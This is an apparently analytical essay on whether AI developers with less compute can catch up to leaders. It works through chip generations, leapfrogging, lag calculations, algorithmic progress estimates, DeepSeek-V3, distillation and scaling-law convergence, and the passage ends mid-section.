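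Companies buying new chips have mostly switched from Nvidia's H100 and H200 to its newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the B300, a Blackwell chip, makes up most of the computing capacity Nvidia sells. Epoch AI estimates that sales of the H100 and H200 fell from about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later.

A chip that is no longer worth buying may still be worth keeping, though. Going by the prices, power ratings and peak speeds in the same estimates, a B300 performs about 1.5 times as many 8-bit operations per dollar as an H100, but only about 1.3 times as many per watt. Someone who already owns an H100 mainly has to pay for its electricity and upkeep, so they have little reason to switch it off. But a B300 does about 2.3 times as much as the older A100 with the same power, so an owner short of electricity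 might replace A100s that still work.

The evidence comes from a period of shortage, when customers were renting even old chips. If supply caught up with demand, rental prices could fall so far that some old chips would not be worth running. In the meantime, the leader has the advantage of being able to serve customers on its old chips and train on its new ones, but at current growth rates chips more than a year old make up only 30 to 40 percent of its capacity.

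### Samsung and the theory of leapfrogging

A newcomer can even take the lead, as Samsung did in DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. Samsung entered the market in 1983, when American and Japanese companies had been making DRAM for more than a decade. It skipped the earliest generations and began with 64-kilobit chips, using a design licensed from the American company Micron. Each new generation held four times as much data and required new production equipment, so experience with old factories protected the incumbents less and less. Samsung lost heavily when memory prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, but its parent group kept investing, and by the early 1990s Samsung was the world's largest DRAM producer.

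Economists call it leapfrogging when a latecomer uses a new technology to overtake the leader. Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that a new technology opens a "window of opportunity" for latecomers because, early on, much of the necessary knowledge is public and nobody has much experience. Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon formalized the idea in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993). In their model, the leading country is so good at the old technology that the new one initially looks worse to it. A lagging country with lower wages has less to lose by switching, so it adopts the new technology, improves with practice and eventually overtakes the leader.

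Leapfrogging depends on the new technology being unattractive to the leader at first, and on the leader's experience being of little use with it. AI chips meet neither condition. The leading AI companies are eager to get each new generation, and a team that has trained models on H100s can apply most of what it learned to B300s. A new way of building AI that made existing expertise irrelevant would be more likely to allow leapfrogging than a new chip.

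Samsung only partly fits the model, because its established competitors also moved to the new generations. Its willingness to keep investing through years of losses mattered at least as much as the technological leap. An AI company can copy that sustained investment more easily than the leap, provided someone will fund it.

### What keeps its value when the chips are replaced

Know-how is probably the leader's most durable advantage. Musk said that engineers working on Grok 4.8 had spent considerable time cleaning the data that teaches a model to follow instructions. According to IBTimes UK, they had also replaced much of the software for training and running models with their own. Newer chips would not have done either job for them. A newcomer can hire people who have done this work elsewhere, but a team still needs time to learn to work together. Musk cites his AI operation's youth as a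 reason it is behind.

A site with a large power supply also outlasts the chips inside it, and its owner can expand it. Epoch AI estimates that capacity at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, rose from 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 690,000 in March 2026. A newcomer may have to wait for new power plants. Large ones in the United States have historically taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI.

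xAI's second site, Colossus 2, went from no working capacity in February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents by October. SpaceX now has about 1.4 gigawatts and plans to approach 10 by the end of 2027, though Musk's schedules often slip.

Long-term supply contracts matter most during a shortage, when a newcomer has to wait behind earlier customers however much money it has. But a contract may not cover demand that grows after it is signed. Anthropic was an established customer of the chip and cloud companies and still had to limit its users until it could rent Colossus 1.

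Software is only a limited barrier to newcomers, because they can buy Nvidia's chips and use the same widely available tools as the leaders. Those chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and programs tuned for them need work before they run well on another company's chips. The leaders can also shop around for cheaper computing, because they are not confined to one supplier. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and OpenAI plans to use chips from AMD and Amazon alongside Nvidia's. A newcomer can do the same only once it has engineers who know how to move the software.

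## Does cheaper computing help the follower more, or the leader?

Few companies can match a leader's purchases the way xAI did. Most followers can buy the newest chips but can afford far fewer than the leader. Cheaper computing lets them match each of the leader's old models sooner, but it doesn't increase their share of computing power, because the leader gets the same discount.

### One improvement, two effects

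The access effect and the performance effect come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examines whether AI companies with a lot of data would lose their advantage once training required less of it. The paper treats performance as a function f(d) of the amount of data d. A better method makes d as useful as some larger amount g(d), so performance rises from f(d) to f(g(d)). On a graph of performance against data, the access effect moves the curve to the left and the performance effect moves it up.

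How much an improvement helps a poorer follower catch up depends on whether it multiplies everyone's data by the same factor or adds the same amount to everyone's. Tucker and colleagues consider both cases. Suppose the leader has 100 units of data and the follower has 10. If an improvement triples both, the leader still has ten times as much. If it gives each of them 50 more units, the leader has 150 and the follower has 60, so the leader has only 2.5 times as much.

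Pilz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to money spent on training compute. Their "compute efficiency" is the performance gained per dollar spent, and it can improve very quickly. Training a model to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose a large investor has $1 billion, a mid-sized company $50 million and a hobbyist $500,000, and that training a model with Capability X costs $2 billion today. At the rates Scharre used in 2024, better chips and algorithms together divide the cost of reaching a given performance by 3.7 each year. The large investor could then afford Capability X in about six months, the mid-sized company in 2.8 years and the hobbyist in 6.3 years.

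By the time the mid-sized company reaches Capability X, the large investor can afford 20 times the effective compute that capability requires, so it is as far ahead in compute as it was at the start. Pilz and colleagues expect this to push smaller companies into niches. They point to small language models that did worse than GPT-4 on general tests but better in finance or coding.

The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that nobody uses an AI model trained by someone else. None of these assumptions is quite true. The first matters most for the effect of hardware progress and is the easiest to quantify.

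### From a compute ratio to a time lag

The compute ratio stays constant even when budgets grow, as long as they grow at the same rate. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows steadily and is e^(gt) times its starting value after t years. Here g is the natural logarithm (ln) of the yearly growth factor, so something that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.69. Like doublings per year, these rates can be added together.

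If the follower always has 1/R of the leader's effective compute, it has now reached the level the leader had L years ago:

e^(g(t − L)) = e^(gt) / R

which gives

L = ln R / g.

Scharre's figures give annual growth rates, in natural logs, of 0.33 for chips, 0.86 for spending and 0.99 for algorithms, whose efficiency doubled every 8.4 months. Together, effective compute grows at 2.18 a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is therefore ln(10) / 2.18 = 2.30 / 2.18 = 1.06 years behind, or about 13 months.

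If chips stopped improving and everything else continued, g would fall to 1.85 and the lag would grow to 15 months. Chip progress therefore shortens the lag, but only by about two months.

Even very large differences in compute produce fairly modest lags. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 25 months behind, only twice as far behind as a follower with a tenth.

### When the follower's budget stands still

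Leaders' and followers' budgets rarely grow at the same rate. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the largest investors accounted for most of the increase. A university or a small company can't increase its spending that quickly.

Suppose the follower spends the same amount every year. Better chips and algorithms still increase its effective compute at a rate of 0.33 + 0.99 = 1.32, or 3.7-fold a year. The leader also benefits from rising spending, so its effective compute grows 8.8-fold. Starting from a ratio of ten, the follower falls behind as follows:

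| Years from now | Compute ratio | Years since the leader was at the follower's level | Years until the follower reaches the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 24 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 56 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 131 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 730 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The last column is the forward-looking lag, which is

(ln R + 0.86t) / (0.33 + 0.99)

where R is the ratio at the start and t is the number of years since then. It grows by 0.86 / 1.32, or about 0.65 years, for every year that passes. The backward-looking lag in the third column grows more slowly, by 0.86 / 2.18, or 0.39 years per year.

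By this reckoning, the lag grows in both cases because the leader's spending grows (the 0.86). If that spending stayed flat, the lag would stay constant however fast chips improved. Chip progress appears only in the denominator, so faster progress makes the lag grow more slowly. Without any chip progress, the forward-looking lag would grow by 0.87 years per year instead of 0.65.

The follower in the table still makes progress. In Scharre's projection, the cost of matching GPT-4 falls from $50 million in 2022 to $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. A laboratory with a fixed budget of $4 million can match GPT-4 after two years, but the frontier has moved much further by then.

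The lag can grow without the models' capabilities growing further apart. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will make capabilities converge even if one developer's compute grows exponentially faster. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) builds on that work and argues that the long-run result depends on how compute translates into performance.

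### The same sums with current rates

Epoch AI puts current growth at fivefold for training compute and 1.49-fold for chip performance per dollar. The natural logarithms of these rates are 1.61 and 0.40, which leaves 1.21 for spending. The table keeps Scharre's 0.99 for algorithms at both dates because estimates vary so much.

| | 2024 rates | Current rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.33 | 0.40 |
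| Spending | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| Algorithms | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lag when the leader always has ten times the compute | 13 months | 11 months |
| The same lag without chip progress | 15 months | 13 months |
| Yearly growth of the forward-looking lag, follower's budget flat | 0.65 years | 0.87 years |
| The same growth without chip progress | 0.87 years | 1.22 years |

Faster growth at the frontier has helped followers that can keep pace and hurt those that can't. A follower that raises its budget as fast as the leader is now about two months closer to the leader than it would have been at the 2024 rates. For a follower with a flat budget, the wait to match the frontier now grows by more than ten months a year.

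In an intermediate case, where the follower doubles its budget every year, the wait grows by only about three months a year. A poorer company can even raise its spending faster than a richer one. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic has been spending somewhat less than OpenAI, but at those rates the ratio of OpenAI's spending to Anthropic's falls by a quarter each year.

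The rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain number in these calculations. The estimate Scharre used has a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 13 months per doubling. With current rates for everything else, the lag for a tenfold ratio is between 9 and 12 months, and the flat-budget follower's wait grows by 0.6 to 1.2 years each year.

The rate of chip progress makes less difference. If spending keeps growing at its present rate, the lag for a tenfold ratio is 10 to 11 months across Epoch AI's range for chip progress. If chips improved by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 1.49, the lag would fall only to about nine months.

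The weakest assumption is probably that the leader would keep raising its spending just as fast if chips stopped improving. Cheaper computing can increase total spending on it (the Jevons paradox), so without better chips the leader's spending might grow more slowly. If it would have grown 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, the flat-budget follower's wait would grow by 0.87 years per year, the same as it does now. If it would have grown more slowly than that, chip progress is making this follower's wait grow faster.

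It is hard to know what the leaders would have done without better chips, but a drop from 3.4-fold to 2.4-fold growth seems plausible. The case that chip progress helps followers is therefore much stronger for followers whose budgets keep growing than for other followers.

### When followers don't get the same improvements

The poorer follower may not get every improvement as soon as the leader does. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such advances now spread mainly when employees change jobs.

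*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it covers. Techniques specific to one developer also mattered a great deal, since the compute needed to reach a given capability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61. Most of these techniques seem to help developers make smaller, cheaper models, while the lead in the most capable models depends more on compute.

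A leader's secret methods multiply its advantage in compute. If they are three times as efficient as the follower's methods, a tenfold advantage in compute becomes a thirtyfold advantage in effective compute, which adds about five months to the follower's lag at current rates. But secrets leak, and followers sometimes benefit just from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

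Improvements in chips can also be unequal. Epoch AI finds that Google's own chips have a price advantage of about 2.5-fold over Nvidia's GB300. Between two developers with equal budgets and equally good methods, that advantage would put the one using Google's chips about four months ahead, and probably less in practice.

Among companies that own their chips, those whose spending grows faster have newer chips on average. This matters because, in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better software improves every chip a company already has, but the company must buy new chips to benefit from better hardware. If every company keeps its chips for four years, then at current rates of hardware progress, a fleet bought with a flat budget gives about half as much computation per dollar of purchase price as new chips would. A fleet bought with a budget that grows 3.4-fold a year gives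 about three-quarters as much. This difference puts a follower with a flat budget roughly another two months behind, unless it rents the newest chips instead.

### When followers use the leader's models

A follower that only needs a capability can pay to use someone else's model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls by a factor of five to ten each year. However, the model's owner can raise the price, restrict how customers use it or cut them off.

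Open-weight models give the follower more control. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models bring frontier performance to consumer hardware within a year. Training such a model from scratch on a flat budget of a few thousand dollars would take far longer.

A released model resembles the improvement that adds the same amount to everyone's data. It gives the hobbyist and the large company the same starting point, which is worth far more to the hobbyist. Cheaper chips can't reduce the ratio between them in this way. But a follower who relies on a released model depends on a company with a large budget choosing to give its model away, and gets no closer to training a frontier model itself.

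Theft is another way to avoid the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors or governments might try to steal a model's parameters. If they succeeded, the difference in training budgets would hardly matter.

### When a constant lag still matters

A lag of 11 months may be harmless to a company that wants to summarise documents, but it matters more when a model has to pass some threshold before it is useful. A self-driving car that needs constant human intervention has little commercial value, and a language model that can't write coherent sentences is no use as a chatbot. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to pass such thresholds first and to face less competition, or even hold a monopoly, until others can afford to follow. Most thresholds are gradual, so the monopoly will usually begin and end gradually too.

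In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before many others can reproduce a new capability the "critical period". They focus mainly on capabilities such as cyberattacks, because governments could use this time to prepare defences. If the leader's budget stays ten times the next developer's, the next developer matches a new capability after about 11 months at current rates. If the next developer's budget stays flat, it takes 20 months to match a capability that appears today, and longer for each later one.

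Faster chip progress shortens the leader's monopoly on each new capability, but it also brings the next monopoly sooner. Suppose a valuable new capability appears every time the leader's effective compute triples. A leader with ten times the follower's compute will then have about two capabilities that the follower lacks, whether tripling takes five months or five years. Faster progress helps customers who want last year's capabilities, but anyone who insists on the newest ones still has to buy from the leader.

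Pilz and colleagues mention lawsuits and entertainment, along with trading, as markets where being slightly better is worth a lot. If cheaper computing benefits everyone equally, it doesn't change who has the best model, and Tucker and colleagues conclude that it would have no effect on who wins in a pure winner-take-all market. Large companies may also make more money from the same improvement. If a better model increases user engagement by 5 percent, that is worth much more to a company with a billion users than to one with a million.

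Even in trading, a lead in computing can lose some of its value. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) gives a worked example in which the benefit of upgrading to a more powerful AI falls by more than half as advanced AI becomes widespread. Other investors' trades have already moved prices to reflect much of what the upgrade would have revealed. A trader with less computing power can learn from those prices without repeating the calculation.

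The compute ratio can also matter more than the lag when developers deploy their models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a large compute advantage remains valuable even if a rival's models are equally good, because the country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI workers. Faster chips let both countries run more of them, but the ratio is still ten to one.

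## Can better algorithms make up for the hardware a follower lacks?

A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could train an equally good model if its methods were ten times as efficient. Methods do improve quickly, but estimates of the rate range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because some describe progress at the frontier, while others describe how fast followers can reproduce existing frontier results.

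### What the estimates measure

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law,

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of data count for more every year, as if the model were larger and had read more. The result was a roughly 3-fold gain each year, the rate behind the lag calculations in the previous section.

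This estimate covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained a lot from post-training, for example by teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. The estimate for pre-training also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false.

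Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a measure that works for both weak and strong models, since most tests quickly become too easy. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. Fitting this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests put all the models on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index.

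Working out how much of the rise in capability came from better methods requires knowing how much extra compute adds when methods stay the same. The estimate of compute's effect is based on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama family. The main result is a 6-fold gain each year, with a range of 2 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimates, using a simpler method. Scher tracked how the least training compute used to reach a given score on Artificial Analysis' index fell between 2023 and 2025. This measures catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. The median rate across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

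The median is more believable, because the results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The series with the 30,000-fold result began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a great deal of compute for the result it got, not because anyone had discovered a tenfold improvement that week.

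Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that Scher's results were mostly due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, another compute-heavy model. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection. Shah still thinks the method exaggerates progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agrees that 3-fold is too low for catch-up progress. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a particular score, and Shah forecast a fall of about 13-fold. Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests, so it is hard to check whose forecast was closer.

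Higher running costs can offset part of the saving in training. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months later and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a 40-fold gain in training efficiency per year. But it reasons at length before answering and costs more to run.

Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold.

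### How long a follower would have to wait

Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier because the follower already knows the goal is achievable, can often read how someone else achieved it, and can train on text generated by the model it wants to match.

Suppose a follower has 1/R of the leader's training compute and never adds any more. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of c each year after the leader first reaches it, the follower will match today's frontier after

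ln R / ln c

years. Meanwhile, the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, so the wait lengthens by ln 5 / ln c years with every year that passes. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower waits this long:

| Catch-up progress per year | Wait to match today's frontier | How much the wait grows each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 18 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 11 months |
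| 16× | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 5 months |

Better methods can therefore make up for a tenfold hardware shortage in about a year, if the follower only wants to match an existing model. The follower still has to keep buying chips, because the wait to match each new model keeps growing at any of these rates. Spending a flat budget on the newest chips helps somewhat. At 16-fold progress, it shortens the wait to about nine months and slows its growth to just under five months a year.

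### Do small developers get the same gains?

All these calculations assume that an improvement saves everyone the same proportion of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements, on their own, reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. The trend that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

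Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that work better in larger training runs. The main one is the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and is now used in nearly all language models. Epoch AI reports that in these experiments the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023, its advantage is 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data adds another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 percent of the doublings in efficiency that the study could reconstruct.

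Better algorithms have helped much less with very small models. Over a decade, they may give only a 20-fold gain for a training run of 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's Law.

This result depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the largest runs they are supposed to explain. The experiments also don't test better training data.

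Even if the extrapolation is right, it mainly affects hobbyists and university groups. The study's 352-fold figure applies to training runs of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese follower, used nearly 300 times as many to train its V3.2 model, so it gets the full benefit of the Transformer. When the leader and the follower use the same design, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage in compute. The Transformer also makes that advantage more valuable, because it turns extra compute into performance more effectively than the LSTM did.

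### Who can afford to find the next improvement?

An improvement that helps mostly at large scale can look worthless in a small experiment. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It became important only when models grew.

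Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago also tested improvements that work at any scale. Three of them combined made training a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 about 3.5 times as efficient, compared with 10 to 50 times for the Transformer at large scale. Josephson concludes that developers with a lot of compute have a significant advantage in research, because they can recognize the most valuable ideas. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, counters that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100 chips.

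Inventing a new algorithm has usually taken less hardware than this suggests. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 back to the papers that introduced them. About half could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak could repeat them in just over a day.

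So the most valuable large-scale improvement on record took very little compute to invent. But its inventors may have tried many other things first, and Barnett can count only the experiments they published. The count also leaves out anything OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has kept secret, and it gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer.

The compute needed for research is rising too. For the innovations Barnett studied, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If hardware requirements stay on trend, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. This would exclude most universities, but a well-funded follower can rent that many.

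Data on finished models is less encouraging for followers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates how much of the performance of 809 models came from compute and how much from technique. Compute explains 77 percent of the performance of the best model from the first year of the data, and 88 percent for the best model from the final nine months. Over that time, the compute used for the top models grew almost 5,000-fold.

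Below the frontier, better methods let major developers reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with one-fiftieth of the compute they had needed about two years earlier. But the data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which improved through post-training as well as scale. The study also relied on outsiders' guesses about compute for some of the largest closed models. It is therefore good evidence that followers could reproduce older performance with much less compute, but weaker evidence about what they can do today.

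### What DeepSeek-V3 achieved

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the usual example of clever methods making up for scarce hardware. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls. V3 performed about as well as or better than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier after using 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s.

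Most of the saving came from a "mixture of experts", which divides a model into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, while Llama uses all 405 billion. V3 needs about one-eleventh as much arithmetic as Llama for each word of training text, and the two models were trained on similar amounts of text. DeepSeek also found a better way to spread the work evenly among the experts, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, reduces memory use by compressing what the model stores about earlier words.

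DeepSeek arrived at the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million by assuming that each chip rented for $2 an hour. The figure covers one successful training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged, and also salaries and the cost of buying and housing the chips, so a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have built V3.

Epoch AI argues that V3 was impressive but not highly unusual, since methods had been improving at about this pace for years. The comparison with Llama seems to contradict this. V3 reduced the compute needed by a factor of about ten in five months, while 3-fold annual progress would have reduced it by a factor of 1.6, and even 60-fold annual progress by only 5.5.

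The most likely explanation is that Llama was easy to beat on efficiency. Shah says it is widely seen as a case where a developer used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. DeepSeek also shows little sign of a general advantage over Meta. In the "Secret Sauce" study, DeepSeek's models were on average 2.3 times as efficient as those of small developers, while the same calculation gives about 4.8 for Meta. Neither estimate is precise, but V3 looks more like one very efficient model than the product of a consistently better lab.

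DeepSeek helped its competitors by publishing its methods. Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to work in much larger training runs, so a leader can adopt them and still have more compute than its followers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that companies usually put the savings from more efficient training entirely into training smarter models.

### How methods reach followers

DeepSeek took most of the innovations in its V3 model from other groups' publications. Of the 17 that Barnett lists, only five came from DeepSeek, and Barnett suspects that even this overstates its share because companies tend to cite their own work.

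Many Chinese developers still build on one another's published innovations, which lets good ideas spread quickly, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert, who develops open models at the research institute Ai2, says ideas spread less formally in Silicon Valley, where employees of rival companies meet after work and discuss technical secrets. The leading American companies now reveal less in print, but they can't easily stop these conversations.

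Open-weight models help spread methods as well as capabilities. When Llama was the best open-weight model, researchers in both countries used it for their experiments, and their findings contributed to later models. Researchers now use Alibaba's Qwen in the same way.

Training data is harder to copy than an algorithm. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for their models, and have little reason to give either away. If Epoch AI is right that better data accounts for most of the progress in efficiency, a follower could know exactly how a leading model works and still be unable to train one as cheaply.

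### How much of this is distillation?

Distillation lets a follower train its model to imitate answers collected from a stronger model, instead of paying experts to write them. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of a language model called BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. Its developers had full access to BERT, while a company copying a closed rival usually sees only the text the rival's model produces.

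That 3 percent also leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation saves the follower money because somebody else has already paid to train the teacher model. For the same reason, it can't take the follower past the frontier. Epoch AI notes that distillation lowers the cost of existing capabilities without giving access to higher ones.

Lambert believes that constant distillation from the best closed models probably explains much of how open-model developers keep up. Comparing two of the estimates above gives a rough limit on its contribution. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models and found 6-fold annual progress, while Scher included them and got a median of 16-fold. If distillation explained the whole difference, it would account for about a third of the pace of catch-up, measured in doublings, and would cut the wait for a follower with a tenth of the leader's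 compute from 15 months to 10.

Distillation's true share could be lower, because the two estimates also differ in their data and methods, and Ho, Denain and colleagues got similar results when they put the distilled models back in. The share could also be higher, because developers rarely disclose distillation and some distilled models probably remained in the sample. Either way, followers would still be improving quickly without distillation.

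A leader can make distillation harder by restricting who uses its models. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. But a company that sells its model to the public can't easily tell which customers are collecting the model's answers to train a competitor.

Changes in training may do more to protect the leaders. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. A follower can still start by training its model on a stronger model's answers, but to improve further, its own model has to learn by attempting tasks, which takes a lot of computing power.

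## Does extra compute buy the leader less and less?

A leader can also do reinforcement learning on a larger scale than its followers. But each tenfold increase in training compute reduces a model's loss by less than the one before, so a leader could end up paying enormous sums for a model that predicts text only slightly better than a cheap one. Whether the follower has then caught up depends on how much that slight difference matters in practice.

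### Why the difference in loss grows and then shrinks

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues compare two imaginary developers. The "meek" one always has $1,000 to train a model. The leader also starts with $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). Their loss follows the scaling law

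L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

where C is effective compute, L₀ is 1.7, A is 1070 and α is 0.155. L₀ is a floor. Even a perfect model couldn't always guess the next word, because the writer might have chosen a different one. The rest is avoidable loss, which falls as compute grows.

At the start, $1,000 buys about 10^20 operations, so both developers have an avoidable loss of 1070 × (10^20)^(−0.155), or 0.85. The follower's effective compute then grows 3.9-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8), which cuts its avoidable loss by 19 percent a year. The leader's grows 14-fold a year, which cuts its avoidable loss by 34 percent a year.

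| Year | Leader's compute advantage | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6× | 2.388 | 2.265 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 45× | 2.150 | 1.949 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 580× | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 336,000× | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 |

The leader's advantage in loss grows at first because the leader improves faster. But the leader's loss can't go below 1.7, so its advantage can never exceed the amount by which the follower's loss is above 1.7, and that amount keeps shrinking. The advantage peaks after 3.3 years. By year 10, the leader is spending $336 million on a training run, and its advantage is smaller than it was after one year.

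The follower gains on the leader because it gets better chips and algorithms for free. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, the follower's loss would stay at 2.55 and the difference between its loss and the leader's would grow towards 0.85. If only chips stopped improving and the leader kept raising its spending, the difference after ten years would be 0.15 instead of 0.09. Hardware progress therefore helps the follower catch up in this model.

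The leader might also decide that the extra improvement isn't worth the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the next generation of frontier models will each need $1 billion to $10 billion of computing. If revenue doesn't keep up, companies may cut their investment sharply, and the leader's compute advantage would stop growing.

### Does this match real models?

The imaginary race starts in 2017, when a $1,000 training run could still produce a leading model. By this calculation, the leader's advantage over a $1,000 run peaked around 2020 and has been shrinking since. That is hard to believe, because the leading models of 2020 could do far less than today's.

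When the difference peaks depends heavily on α. With α = 0.057, from an older scaling law, it would peak after nine or ten years instead of three. Gundlach and colleagues say their conclusions don't depend much on such choices, which is true of the eventual convergence but not of when it begins.

They also compared real models' scores on the MMLU-Pro test. The best model that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (words or parts of words) came much closer to the best model at any price. But this compares the price of running models, not the cost of training them, and a company with a huge training budget may well sell a cheap model. Scores on the test also have to converge as they approach 100 percent.

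Comparing models by size comes closer to testing the theory, since small models generally take less compute to train. The difference in performance between 7-billion-parameter models and the best models seemed constant or growing. Gundlach and colleagues consider these data inconclusive. Their theory predicted that the difference would peak around 2027 for models of this size, but the largest difference they observed on MMLU-Pro came in 2023 and 2024.

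The theory also assumes that every developer uses the same kind of data and trains models to predict human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the theory applies to models that learn from their own attempts, as in reinforcement learning. This is a serious limitation because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, and a model trained that way can learn things that no human text contains.

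### What a small difference in loss can hide

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which any good model can predict easily. Only a tiny share of text involves elementary arithmetic, for example, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that share correctly. Two models could therefore have almost the same loss even though only one of them can add.

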